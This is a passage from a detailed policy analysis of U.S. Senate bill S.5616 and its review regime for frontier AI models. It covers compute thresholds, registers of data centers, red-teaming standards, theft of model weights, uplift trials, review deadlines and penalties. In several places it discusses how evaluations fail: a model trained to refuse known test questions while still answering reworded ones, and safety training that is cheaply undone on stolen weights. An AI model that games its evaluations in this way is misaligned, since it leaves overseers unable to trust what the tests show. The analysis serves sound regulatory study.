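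The rule also considers where a customer's parent company is headquartered, not just where the customer is incorporated, which S.5616's definition of a foreign person did not do. But BIS (2026) says the rule targets data centers in third countries, and it does not seem to cover an American provider renting out chips that stay in the United States. Moolenaar and Gottheimer were also concerned about that case, and Moolenaar accused China of seeking "backdoor access to U.S. data centers".

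### The register of data centers

S.5616 would also have required the owner of any data center with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second to report it to the new office. Biden's order used the same cutoff. At full speed, a center at the cutoff would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations.

In practice it would take longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and some of them fail. At 40% of theoretical capacity, a plausible figure for a large training run:

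10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

A center a quarter of that size, running equally efficiently, would need about 116 days. Developers can train for that long, so a company could have produced a frontier model at a data center too small for the register. The senators would have needed a cutoff of about 2.4 × 10^19 to include every center able to train such a model within four months. The definition also covered only machines in one place, so several smaller sites working together might have stayed off the register.

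The bill did not say which number format to use when measuring capacity. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The cutoff could therefore have been either 100,000 or 50,000 of these chips.

Section 8 of the U.S. Senate bill would have required owners to report only each center's location and their own names. Biden's order had also called for each cluster's computing power. The owner is often a cloud or property company rather than the developer, so the register would have shown where someone could train a frontier model, but not who was doing so. The bill gave the office no express power to inspect the centers.

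### Notice before training

The framework would have filled much of this gap by requiring developers to notify the overseeing body when developing a frontier model and before starting a training run. S.5616 contained no such requirement. Section 5 required the new office to set up reporting procedures for data centers, customer checks, red-teaming and cybersecurity, and section 7 covered cybersecurity standards. Only section 8 required notice about a particular model, and it applied to a person "seeking to deploy" the model outside the company.

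A developer could therefore have planned and completed a training run, then used the model internally for months, without notifying the government. Officials would not reliably have known which companies were training frontier models, or the size, location and end date of each run. They might never have learned of a model that a company kept for its own use.

The bill might still have let the Secretary of Commerce require notice before a training run. Developers had to follow the red-teaming standards during training and report on how they did so, and the definition of a developer included someone "taking steps to initiate a training run". The Secretary could also set timelines for the duties in section 8, and so might have required the first report before training began. But the bill defined a frontier model partly by the compute used to train it and by whether Americans had access to it.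 A company could have argued that an untrained model met neither condition, so it had nothing to report yet.

The senators did not explain the change when they introduced the bill. In the announcement from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, Moran said they had received feedback from the technology industry, government and others, but did not describe it. There is a reasonable case against the notice. Training plans are valuable trade secrets, and officials could not have done much with the information immediately because neither document gave the government power to stop a training run.

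Still, filing a notice would have cost a developer little compared with training the model. It would have given officials weeks or months to prepare tests and to ask whether the company's security was good enough before the company had a finished model to steal. Under S.5616, officials might have learned of a model only when its developer wanted to release it.

### Red-teaming standards

The framework would have required developers to build in safeguards against the listed risks, and said they "could be required" to report on those safeguards. The senators' bill made the reports mandatory and replaced the general duty to build in safeguards with a duty to follow standards for red-teaming "and other appropriate techniques". The Under Secretary would have had a year to issue the standards, working with the Department of Energy and the federal agencies for technical standards and cybersecurity.

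The standards could also cover how developers chose and processed their training data. For example, officials might have told developers to remove papers on making viruses more dangerous. A model that never learned this material is harder to misuse than one that learned it and was trained to refuse, although a determined user may be able to supply the missing papers.

The sponsors described this part of the bill in milder terms than its text uses. The announcement from Hassan's office says the bill would "help" developers identify best practices for red-teaming, but the text calls them "required standards" and says that developers "shall implement" them. While a model was in training, the bill's review office would have relied mainly on developers' own reports to know whether they were complying. If it chose to review the model before release, it would have had to confirm that the developer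 had met all the bill's requirements, and it could have demanded more material from the company. The bill also specifically allowed the office to create ways to verify compliance on cybersecurity.

### Stolen model weights

The framework called for cybersecurity standards to prevent models from being leaked or stolen. Under S.5616, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would have developed these standards or picked existing ones, in coordination with the National Security Agency and others. Developers would have had to follow them. The bill set no deadline for CISA, although it required the red-teaming and know-your-customer standards within a year.

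Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and weeks or months, but copying one is quick. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Transferring them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. A thief would need about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the model, and a few more to run it comfortably. Controls aimed at large chip purchases would probably miss an order that small.

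Theft also defeats most of the safeguards a developer adds later. A company that offers a model over the internet keeps the weights on computers it controls, so it can filter dangerous requests, ban suspicious users and fix flaws as it finds them. Someone with a stolen copy can run it without any of these protections. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but MIRI had warned the senators that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo this. A model stolen before its safety training is finished may refuse few requests to begin with. After a theft, a government ban on releasing the model would come too late, since nobody can recall the stolen copies.

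The security standards applied only to developers, although a model's weights may be stored in another company's data center. CISA could have told developers to use only data centers that met the same standards, but section 7 did not require this.

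## How a model would win permission to be released

Under the framework, a developer would have needed a license before releasing a frontier model. The senators dropped this requirement when they wrote S.5616. A developer would instead have tested its own model, sent the results to the Commerce Department, and released the model unless an official forbade it.

The framework and the bill would have differed most when officials did nothing. If a company had submitted a model just before a government shutdown closed the responsible office for six weeks, the framework would have required it to wait for the office to reopen and issue a license, while the bill would probably have let it release the model during the shutdown.

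### Licenses in tiers

The framework covers release in two short paragraphs. Developers would "undergo evaluation", which could consider only the model's safeguards against the listed risks. The senators did not specify who would conduct the evaluation. The license would then set how widely the developer could share the model. It might permit open release for a low-risk model, allowing anyone to download the weights. For a riskier model, it might permit only limited public use or access for vetted customers.

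Tiers make sense because a model's danger depends partly on how people access it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that open-weight models largely lack the safeguards a company can apply on its own servers. With a tiered license, officials could have let a company offer a model through its website while barring it from publishing the weights.

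Outside Congress, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and the youth organization Encode Justice backed tiered federal licensing in the institute's paper *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, but they had the broader Blumenthal–Hawley plan in mind.

*AI Governance at the Frontier*, a 2025 study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the framework with four other proposals and examined what would have to be true for each to work. It concluded that licensing helps only if it protects national security without making a license too hard for less established companies to get. The framework gave these companies little reassurance because it set no deadline for a decision and offered no appeal, but the senators added both to the bill.

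### The take-home test

The sponsors' announcement, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, calls the bill's evaluation a "take-home test". A new office in the Commerce Department, under an Under Secretary for AI safety, would have had one year to design it. Anyone who wanted to release a frontier model would then have had to run the test and send the office the results with a written notice.

The Under Secretary would also have written standardized scoring guides for judging whether a model had sufficient safeguards. The test had to measure whether the model could produce outputs that raised the listed risks above *baseline risk*, which the U.S. Senate bill defined as a measure of a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without access to a frontier model.

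Here is how this might have worked, using invented numbers. Suppose the office picks a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the skills needed to make a pathogen. To set a baseline, it gives 100 volunteers an internet connection, and four complete the task. The developer then gives another 100 volunteers its model with the safeguards switched off, and 12 succeed. With the safeguards on, five succeed.

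The model could add eight percentage points to the baseline, but the safeguards reduce this to one. If the company plans to keep the model on its own servers, the result with safeguards, five in 100, is more relevant. If it plans to publish the weights, officials should pay more attention to the result without safeguards, 12 in 100, because users could remove most of them.

The bill left the hardest decision, how large an increase to tolerate, to the rubrics. That decision depends partly on whether officials measure the relative or the absolute increase, which the bill did not specify. A rise from one success per 1,000 people to three triples the rate but adds only two successes. A rise from 400 to 500 increases the rate by only a quarter but adds 100.

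The framework also did not specify whose ability evaluators should measure. A chatbot may help a beginner a great deal but a trained virologist hardly at all. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends that evaluators describe more precisely what kind of attacker a test represents, so that others can question the assumption and compare results across models. The office could have set separate baselines for beginners and experts, but this would have required more tests.

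The baseline would also have risen. A person without access to a *frontier* model could still use any model trained with less than 10^26 operations, and those models keep improving. If they raised the number of successes in the invented trial from four to 11, a new frontier model that enabled 12 would seem to add little danger. This reasoning has some merit, because people could already carry out most of the attacks that a ban on the new model was meant to prevent. But the office could have approved every model on these grounds while the total danger kept rising.

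Developers already make comparisons of this kind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a small bioweapons trial that uses another company's released model, Kimi K3, as the baseline. The trial measures how much Beam adds to what people can already get. Under S.5616, the comparison would have been valid only if Kimi K3 was below the compute threshold, because the bill's baseline excluded frontier models even after their release.

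Beam was probably below the threshold itself. It uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token, and Reflection AI pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 2.34 × 10^10 × 2.38 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Reinforcement learning took more compute, but pre-training used only about a thirtieth of the threshold. So Beam would probably have become part of the baseline for larger models without having to take the test.

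### The review calendar

Under the bill, the Under Secretary "may" open a review after receiving a developer's notice. Reviews were therefore optional, and the office could have concentrated on the most worrying models. The reviewers would have scored the developer's results against the rubrics, decided whether the safeguards were sufficient, and checked that the company had met the bill's other requirements.

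The table shows the longest route for an invented model, Heron. It assumes the office uses all the time available and the developer responds to each decision the same day.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Under Secretary accepts the notice for Heron |
| 90 | Deadline for the first review |
| 95 | Deadline for telling the developer about a ban; the developer requests a rereview |
| 185 | Deadline for the rereview |
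| 190 | Deadline for telling the developer about a second ban; the developer appeals to the Secretary of Commerce |
| 280 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision |

A real developer would probably have needed more time. The Under Secretary had to explain a ban and could add technical advice. The company might then have spent weeks improving Heron's safeguards before asking for a rereview. It could also have skipped the rereview and appealed on day 95, which would have required the Secretary to decide by day 185. The bill did not prevent a developer from seeking a rereview and appealing at the same time.

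The appeal was not very independent, because the Secretary is the Under Secretary's superior and both serve the same president. The bill did not mention judicial appeals, but companies can usually challenge a federal agency's final decisions in court.

The first 90 days began when the Under Secretary *accepted* the notice, and the bill set no deadline for accepting it. An overloaded office could have delayed the start by declaring notices incomplete. For a rereview, the 90 days started as soon as the office received the request.

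The bill also did not specify what would happen if the office missed the 90-day deadline. American courts often let an agency act late when the law specifies no consequence for lateness, so a ban on day 100 might have survived a challenge. The five-day limit was stricter, because the Under Secretary could ban a model only after finding its risks insufficiently mitigated and notifying the developer within five days of finishing the review. If the Under Secretary sent the notice on the sixth day, the office might have lost the power to ban the model on the basis of that review.

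By comparison, the voluntary review in President Trump's June 2026 order lasts 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Release during a review

S.5616 did not expressly require a developer to wait for a review to finish before releasing a model. The developer had to run the test, submit the results and obey any ban. A company that submitted its results on Monday could have argued that it was free to release the model on Tuesday.

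The bill's deadline applied to the office, but FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window for its review. The sponsors may well have intended this, and their summary also refers to a "90-day window".

The Commerce Department could probably have closed the gap by using the Secretary's power to set timelines. A rule requiring notice at least 95 days before release would have given the office enough time to finish its work. The Under Secretary also had to write regulations to carry out the review system. But a developer could have challenged a compulsory wait in court because Congress had not included one, and a less cautious administration could have left it out of the rules.

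A late ban would still have had some effect on a model that a company ran on its own servers. Each day of service arguably counts as providing access, so the company would have had to switch Heron off. If it had published the weights instead, people could have kept using their copies.

The sponsors described the evaluations as "similar to CFIUS", the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The comparison fails for open releases, because the president can order a buyer to sell after a risky purchase has gone through, but such an order could not undo the release of a model.

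The sponsors also promised a "presumption of approval". The bill doesn't use those words, but its structure had a similar effect because a model needed no approval and officials had to justify a ban. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the Center for AI Policy praised the presumption and the 90-day deadline as business-friendly, and thought the bill would greatly improve security with little or no harm to innovation. That fairly describes the burden on companies, but the improvement in security would have depended heavily on whether the Commerce Department made them wait.

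A more serious problem was that the office would have had no clear power to reopen a case after release. It could open a review only in response to a developer's notice, and had to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. If researchers found on day 200 that Heron gave excellent advice on making nerve agents, the office could have acted only if the developer had broken another part of the law, for example by hiding test results.

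### What counted as deployment

The bill defined "deploy" as a developer releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". Internal use would therefore have required no test or notice, even if thousands of employees worked with Heron every day.

This matters more as companies use AI to build AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use influences what a company later releases, because its most capable systems help determine what it builds next and how fast. Outsiders cannot examine those decisions. Internal systems may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions sold to the public.

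Other lawmakers have also left this unclear. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", a term that includes supplying it for their own use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organization Apollo Research, reads this as covering internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments for the same reading but calls the question open. The European wording at least gives regulators a basis for arguing that internal deployment is covered, whereas the phrase about custody in S.5616 suggests that it is not.

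The phrase also causes a problem before release, because outside experts who test a model are not part of the developer, and giving them access could have counted as deployment. The developer would then have had to complete the government's test and send its notice before letting outsiders look for problems, even though their findings would have been most useful before those steps. The office could have dealt with this in its regulations, but the bill had no exception for testers.

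Only a developer could "deploy" a model under this definition. Someone who stole a banned model and posted it online unchanged would not be a developer and so would not break the ban, though other laws would cover the theft. If the thief fine-tuned the model first, they would become a developer and could violate the ban.

The bill's definition of deployment treated open release and paid access through a website the same way, and the bill dropped the framework's tiers. Officials could forbid deployment or allow it, but the bill gave them no express power to approve a model for vetted customers only.

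Officials might have reached the same result through negotiation. A developer whose model the office had banned could have proposed a narrower release in its request for a rereview, and officials could have accepted the restriction as mitigating the risk. Publishing the weights later would arguably have been a new deployment requiring a new notice. Still, a tiered license would have put the limits in writing. Under the bill, if a model was safe on a company's servers but dangerous as a download, officials might have had to choose between banning a useful product and trusting the company not to publish it.

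### Who grades the test

MIRI did not want companies to assess themselves and had suggested that the oversight body or another suitable organization carry out audits. The auditors would have tested what a model could do and whether it could cause harm in the settings where it would operate.

The senators instead had developers run the test. The government would design the test and write the rubrics, which kept some protection against cheating. But in a review, officials would assess the results the developer had sent. The bill did not expressly let them rerun the test, although their power to demand "additional materials" might have extended to access to the model.

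Drug regulation is a respectable precedent for this arrangement. Drug companies pay for and run most clinical trials of their own products, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews the data. The companies know their products best, and the government avoids the cost of running every trial. However, a company cannot sell a new drug until the agency approves it, and the agency can inspect trial sites. S.5616 adopted the self-run test but did not clearly adopt either check.

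Unlike drug companies, AI developers can also train their product to do well on a test if they know what is on it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence and of possible safeguards, warns that benchmarks become less reliable when developers optimize models for the score. A model might learn to refuse the questions on the government's test and still answer differently worded ones. The office could keep some questions secret if it ran the test itself, but developers who run the test need to have the questions.

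Outside auditors would also have had problems. CSET cites research on obstacles to auditing AI, including auditors who depend on the companies they examine and standards that don't clearly define what to check. A compulsory audit would have done little good if only a handful of firms could perform it and all of them relied on AI companies for business. This is a good argument for building up government testers or paying auditors through the government, but it does little to justify relying on developers, who have an even stronger interest in the result.

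### How well the tests work

Evaluators use three main methods to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system: automated tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks, red-teaming by experts, and *uplift trials*, which compare how people perform with and without AI, as RAND's experiment did. Uplift trials come closest to the bill's idea of baseline risk.

Two uplift trials published in February 2026 had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Participants with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The researchers had scores from experts without AI for four of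 the task sets, and the beginners with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory with or without AI for eight weeks. Their tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had no human guidance, and the researchers had arranged for the AI models to run without some of their usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

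Both studies used AI models from the same companies and roughly the same period, so the difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap. Knowing what to do in a laboratory is easier than doing it. In the laboratory trial, the models gave participants clear instructions for some procedures, but often gave them the wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

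The laboratory result is less reassuring than it first appears. People with AI succeeded more often at four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample, and they tended to get further through the procedures. Pooling the evidence, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly hindering people or more than doubling their success rate.

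A much larger trial would be needed to tell these apart. With a baseline of 6.6%, suppose a regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting a model that doubles the rate to 13.2%. At the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.066 and p₂ is 0.132, so n is about 317. The trial would need roughly 630 people, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Few developers would run an eight-week laboratory experiment of that size before each release, and a smaller one could easily miss a doubling of the danger.

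The office would probably have relied on cheaper computer-based tests and had to guess how well they predicted what people could do in practice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not carry over to the laboratory. The problem should be smaller for hacking, since attackers also work on computers, though a practice target may be easier to break into than a company with people defending it.

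Tests can also underestimate a model's danger. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often outperformed the beginners they were supposed to be helping, which suggests that the participants had not learned to get the best out of the models. As people become better at using AI, a model could become more dangerous without changing. This makes the bill's lack of a way to reopen a review look worse.

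Misuse tests have the same problem MIRI saw in tests for autonomy, which is that nobody can show the search was thorough enough. A model that fails a dangerous task might succeed with better instructions or tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise concludes that tests cannot prove a model has no hazardous capabilities.

The bill's rubrics were supposed to judge safeguards, which are also difficult to measure. Of the participants Zhang and colleagues asked, almost 90% reported little difficulty getting information relevant to biological misuse despite the models' safeguards. The biosecurity review also describes SPIKE-Bench, a test of protein sequences that language models generate. In that test, whether a model refused a request was a poor guide to how risky its sequences were. A model that usually refused but gave dangerous answers when it didn't could have scored well on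 a rubric that mainly counted refusals.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap" between tests before release and what happens afterwards. In one medical case, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Pre-release tests can still catch obvious dangers and give officials something to investigate, but they are much less suitable as the only basis for deciding that a model is safe.

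### IBM's case against licensing

IBM proposed legal liability and open development instead of licensing. Its head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, argued in June 2024 that a large community of outside experts could find more dangers in a model than a single company examining its own. Roll Call reported that he and a colleague compared this approach to Linux, the open operating system that runs on IBM's mainframes.

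The company had a commercial interest in open software, but its argument deserves an answer. Because pre-release tests are unreliable, a license could delay useful models without stopping many dangerous ones. A court can wait to see what harm a model causes. Liability also gives companies a reason to look for risks that the government doesn't test for.

Liability works best for harms that a company can pay for. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that caused $5 trillion in damage, even a company worth $500 billion could pay at most a tenth of it. The victims would also have to prove that the model made a difference, which is hard when the attacker also used search engines and textbooks. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that waiting for concrete harm before regulating frontier AI would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

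The comparison with Linux has a similar weakness. When outside programmers find a flaw in Linux, the developers can publish a corrected version, and most users want to install it. Someone using an open-weight model to plan an attack has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Outside experts may well find the danger sooner, but they cannot remove it from the copies people already have.

Liability and review can also coexist. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed both, and S.5616 did not protect developers from lawsuits. The bill answered part of IBM's objection by dropping the license. But it left the open models IBM preferred more exposed in one respect, because without tiers, an official worried about an open release had no express power to approve a more restricted one.

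IBM's dispute with the senators is part of a wider debate over whether to regulate AI models or the ways people use them. An IBM official told the Daily Tribune (2025) that governments should regulate high-risk uses and support open innovation instead of "an AI licensing regime". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead recommends regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI. Such rules could cover a company's internal use of its models and would depend less on the result of one test before each release.

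By 2026 IBM was more open to government review. In May its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Fox Business that security reviews should take days or weeks (*IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*). In June he welcomed Trump's order, which included a voluntary 30-day review (Krishna, 2026, *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*). S.5616 allowed 90 days for review and let the government forbid a release.

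## Who would oversee developers, with what staff, money and penalties

In April 2024, the four senators offered Congress four options for an overseer: a new interagency coordinating body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a new agency. Whichever Congress chose, they wanted it staffed by AI scientists and engineers working with specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, according to the framework's text in AGORA. Other parts of the government could lend the specialists.

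### The four options

The senators suggested modeling the coordinating body on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which is chaired by the Treasury Secretary and includes departments such as Defense, State and Commerce. No single department has deep expertise in all of pathogens, hacking and nuclear weapons, so a committee could draw on experts already in government, including people with security clearances. Committees can be slow because their members have to agree, but CFIUS has legal deadlines of 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation. A bigger problem is that CFIUS judges one transaction at a time, while an AI overseer would also have had to write technical standards, which takes a permanent staff.

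The Commerce Department already had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of sensitive goods, including advanced chips, so it could probably have started sooner than a new agency. But it knows less about weapons, and part of its job is to promote American business, which could make its officials reluctant to delay a leading company's product.

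Of the candidates, the Energy Department was the best equipped to handle secret information. It has long experience with classified material, and it runs the national laboratories and some of the government's largest computers. A tester checking whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon has to know the correct answer, which very few people are legally allowed to see. Access to secrets matters much less for testing hacking, because private security companies know a great deal about it.

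The senators suggested a new agency because they believed the risks from frontier models do not fit neatly within any existing agency's responsibilities. A new agency could have hired people specifically for this work and would have had no older duties. But it would have taken the longest to set up, and developers would have kept releasing models in the meantime.

The senators left the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies off the list, although most of the group worked on defense or intelligence. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, later gave a good reason to exclude them: legal restrictions on how those bodies deal with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American AI companies.

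### The proposed office

In S.5616 the sponsors chose Commerce and borrowed some features of the committee. The U.S. Senate bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the department, working with eight named agencies:

- the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services
- BIS and NIST, both in Commerce
- the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is part of the Energy Department
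- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of Homeland Security
- the National Security Agency

Each agency would have had to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year, and the president could have added other agencies.

The president would have appointed the Under Secretary in charge, with the Senate's consent. The Under Secretary would have needed "experience and expertise in national security" but no knowledge of AI. The staff as a whole would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The Under Secretary could have added chemistry, which was not on this list even though chemical weapons were among the risks covered.

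The office could have filled up to 50 posts outside the normal civil-service rules on hiring, pay and dismissal. The cap applied only to these posts. The exemption would have let the Under Secretary hire staff such as AI engineers quickly and pay them above the standard government scale, but it would also have made them easier to fire.

The bill gave Commerce 180 days to open the office. The customer-vetting rules, red-teaming standards, release test, scoring guides and regulations would all have been due one year after enactment. If Commerce had used its full 180 days, the new staff would have had about six months to produce them. The office's first organization chart would have been due on day 360, five days before the rules.

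The bill authorized $50 million for the office, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money in a separate law. The sponsors did not specify how long the $50 million should last. If the office had employed 60 people at an average annual cost of $300,000 each, including overhead, it would have spent $18 million a year on staff. The money would have run out in less than three years, even without any spending on computing or laboratory trials. BIS received $235 million for fiscal year 2026 alone, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The group also cited reports that past underfunding of BIS had contributed to widespread chip smuggling into China.

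Reviewing models might not have strained the office at first. If developers had sent 12 notices a year and every review had taken the full 90 days, about three reviews would have been open at any time. The rules for cloud companies would probably have taken more work, since they covered foreign customers of any size. A lower compute threshold could also have quickly increased the number of reviews, because 100 notices a year would have meant about 25 at once.

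### The AI Safety Institute and its successor

The Biden administration had already set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST when the senators wrote the bill, and companies worked with it voluntarily. S.5616 kept the institute separate from the new office and gave it no power over developers. The bill said NIST "may" use the institute to give developers and the office technical help and advice on reducing the listed risks. The institute could have suggested a better way to test a model, but only the Under Secretary could have required developers to use it.

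The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then in 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and takes part in the administration's testing of models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

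The center does this on very little money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal year 2026, including up to $10 million to expand its AI work through the center. The center's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which is around $80 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The $50 million in S.5616 would have funded the American center for about five years at that level.

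Many people in Washington want the center to have more resources. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), and OpenAI has also called for more money for the center. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding it into a body called CAISI+ that would also coordinate the response to an AI crisis.

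Nobody seems to know how much the center needs. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would authorize $20 million a year for it. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on technical experts. The sponsors of S.5616 had the same problem in 2024 and did not explain how they arrived at $50 million or 50 posts.

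The center has also struggled to keep a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. By November the center had stopped publishing its research. ABC News reported that Congress had begun asking in August why the center no longer released its findings on the safety of certain AI systems.

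### Fines, prison and lawsuits

The framework did not mention penalties. Under S.5616, the Under Secretary would have fined anyone who broke any part of the law up to $1 million a day. A person who knowingly released a banned model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. The Attorney General could also have asked a federal court to enforce the law, for example by ordering a company to take a model offline.

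The fine looks small next to the revenue of a leading developer. Anthropic took in $17 billion in its latest reported quarter, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), or about $185 million a day. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached about $81 billion by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that rate:

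$81 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $222 million a day

$1 million ÷ $222 million ≈ 0.45%

With annual revenue of $81 billion, Anthropic would earn enough to pay the maximum daily fine of $1 million in about six and a half minutes. A year of maximum fines would total $365 million. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models, which would be about $2.4 billion for a company of that size.

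Comparing the fine with a company's total revenue can mislead, however, because a fine deters a company when it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. A cloud provider saves little by failing to check one foreign customer, so $1 million a day is enough to deter it. A developer that releases a valuable model three months early might gain far more than the fine. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by 0.5%, the extra sales would cover the fine, ignoring the cost of running the model. For a start-up with sales of $100,000 a day, the same fine would be ten times its revenue. The Under Secretary could have reduced the fine for a small company, but $1 million a day was the most that any company could be charged for a single breach.

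The threat of prison was much stronger, but it applied only after a ban, and a ban was possible only if the developer had sent its notice. A company that released a model without taking the test or sending the notice would have faced fines and a lawsuit, but its executives would not have committed the bill's only crime. The sponsors could have closed this gap by making it a crime to knowingly release a frontier model without notice.

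Executives who defied a ban would have risked criminal conviction. Prosecutors would have had to prove that a particular person knew about the ban and released the model anyway, which should not have been hard if the office had just sent the company a written explanation. General federal sentencing law can also allow a court to fine a convicted company up to twice its gain from the crime, which could be far more than $1 million a day.

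For a large company that skipped the test, the main deterrent would have been a court order, because ignoring one can bring escalating fines for contempt. But only the Attorney General could have sued under the bill, and no court order could recall weights already published.

### Industry influence and political pressure

Most people who know how to build frontier models work for the companies that the office would have overseen. The office would have had to recruit some of them, and they might have wanted to return to better-paid jobs in the industry. Federal ethics law bars officials from deciding matters in which they have a financial interest. S.5616 added no conflict-of-interest rules, such as a waiting period before a reviewer could join an AI developer.

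Staff borrowed from other agencies would have helped keep the office independent of AI companies, because a nuclear scientist who expects to return to the Energy Department has less reason to please them. But the agencies could have taken their staff back after a year, at about the time they had learned the job. The office would also have depended on developers for most of its information, because developers would have run the tests.

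The bill offered better protection against an official who wanted to punish a company for political reasons. The Under Secretary could ban a model only because of the listed risks, so officials could not lawfully have banned a chatbot for criticizing the president. They also had to use standard scoring guides, send those guides to Congress, and explain each ban to the developer.

The Under Secretary could have favored a company by not reviewing its model, since reviews were optional and he or she did not have to explain a decision not to open one. The office's annual report to Congress had to include the number of reviews and their outcomes, but not the number of notices from developers, so Congress could not have told from those figures how many models the office had let through without a review.

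The Under Secretary had no fixed term, so the president could have dismissed an Under Secretary who banned a politically connected company's model. The Secretary of Commerce could also have reversed the ban on appeal without giving a reason.

The center's recent troubles suggest what the office might have faced. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that moving the center's staff closer to the White House could politicize its findings or lead officials to soften them to suit the technology industry. Others think the move could bring it more attention and money. S.5616 would have given the office a firmer legal basis than the center's and required it to report to Congress every year. But a president could still have left the top job to an acting official, and the office would not have had to publish its findings on individual models.

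ControlAI has proposed a commission similar to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The two parties would have roughly equal numbers of seats, and the president would choose the chair from among the commissioners. This would prevent a single official from quietly approving or blocking a model, though decisions might take longer. A president could still try to remove commissioners. In March 2025, Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has a similar structure. A simpler change to S.5616 would have required the office to publish every notice it received, with trade secrets removed, and to explain any decision not to review a model.

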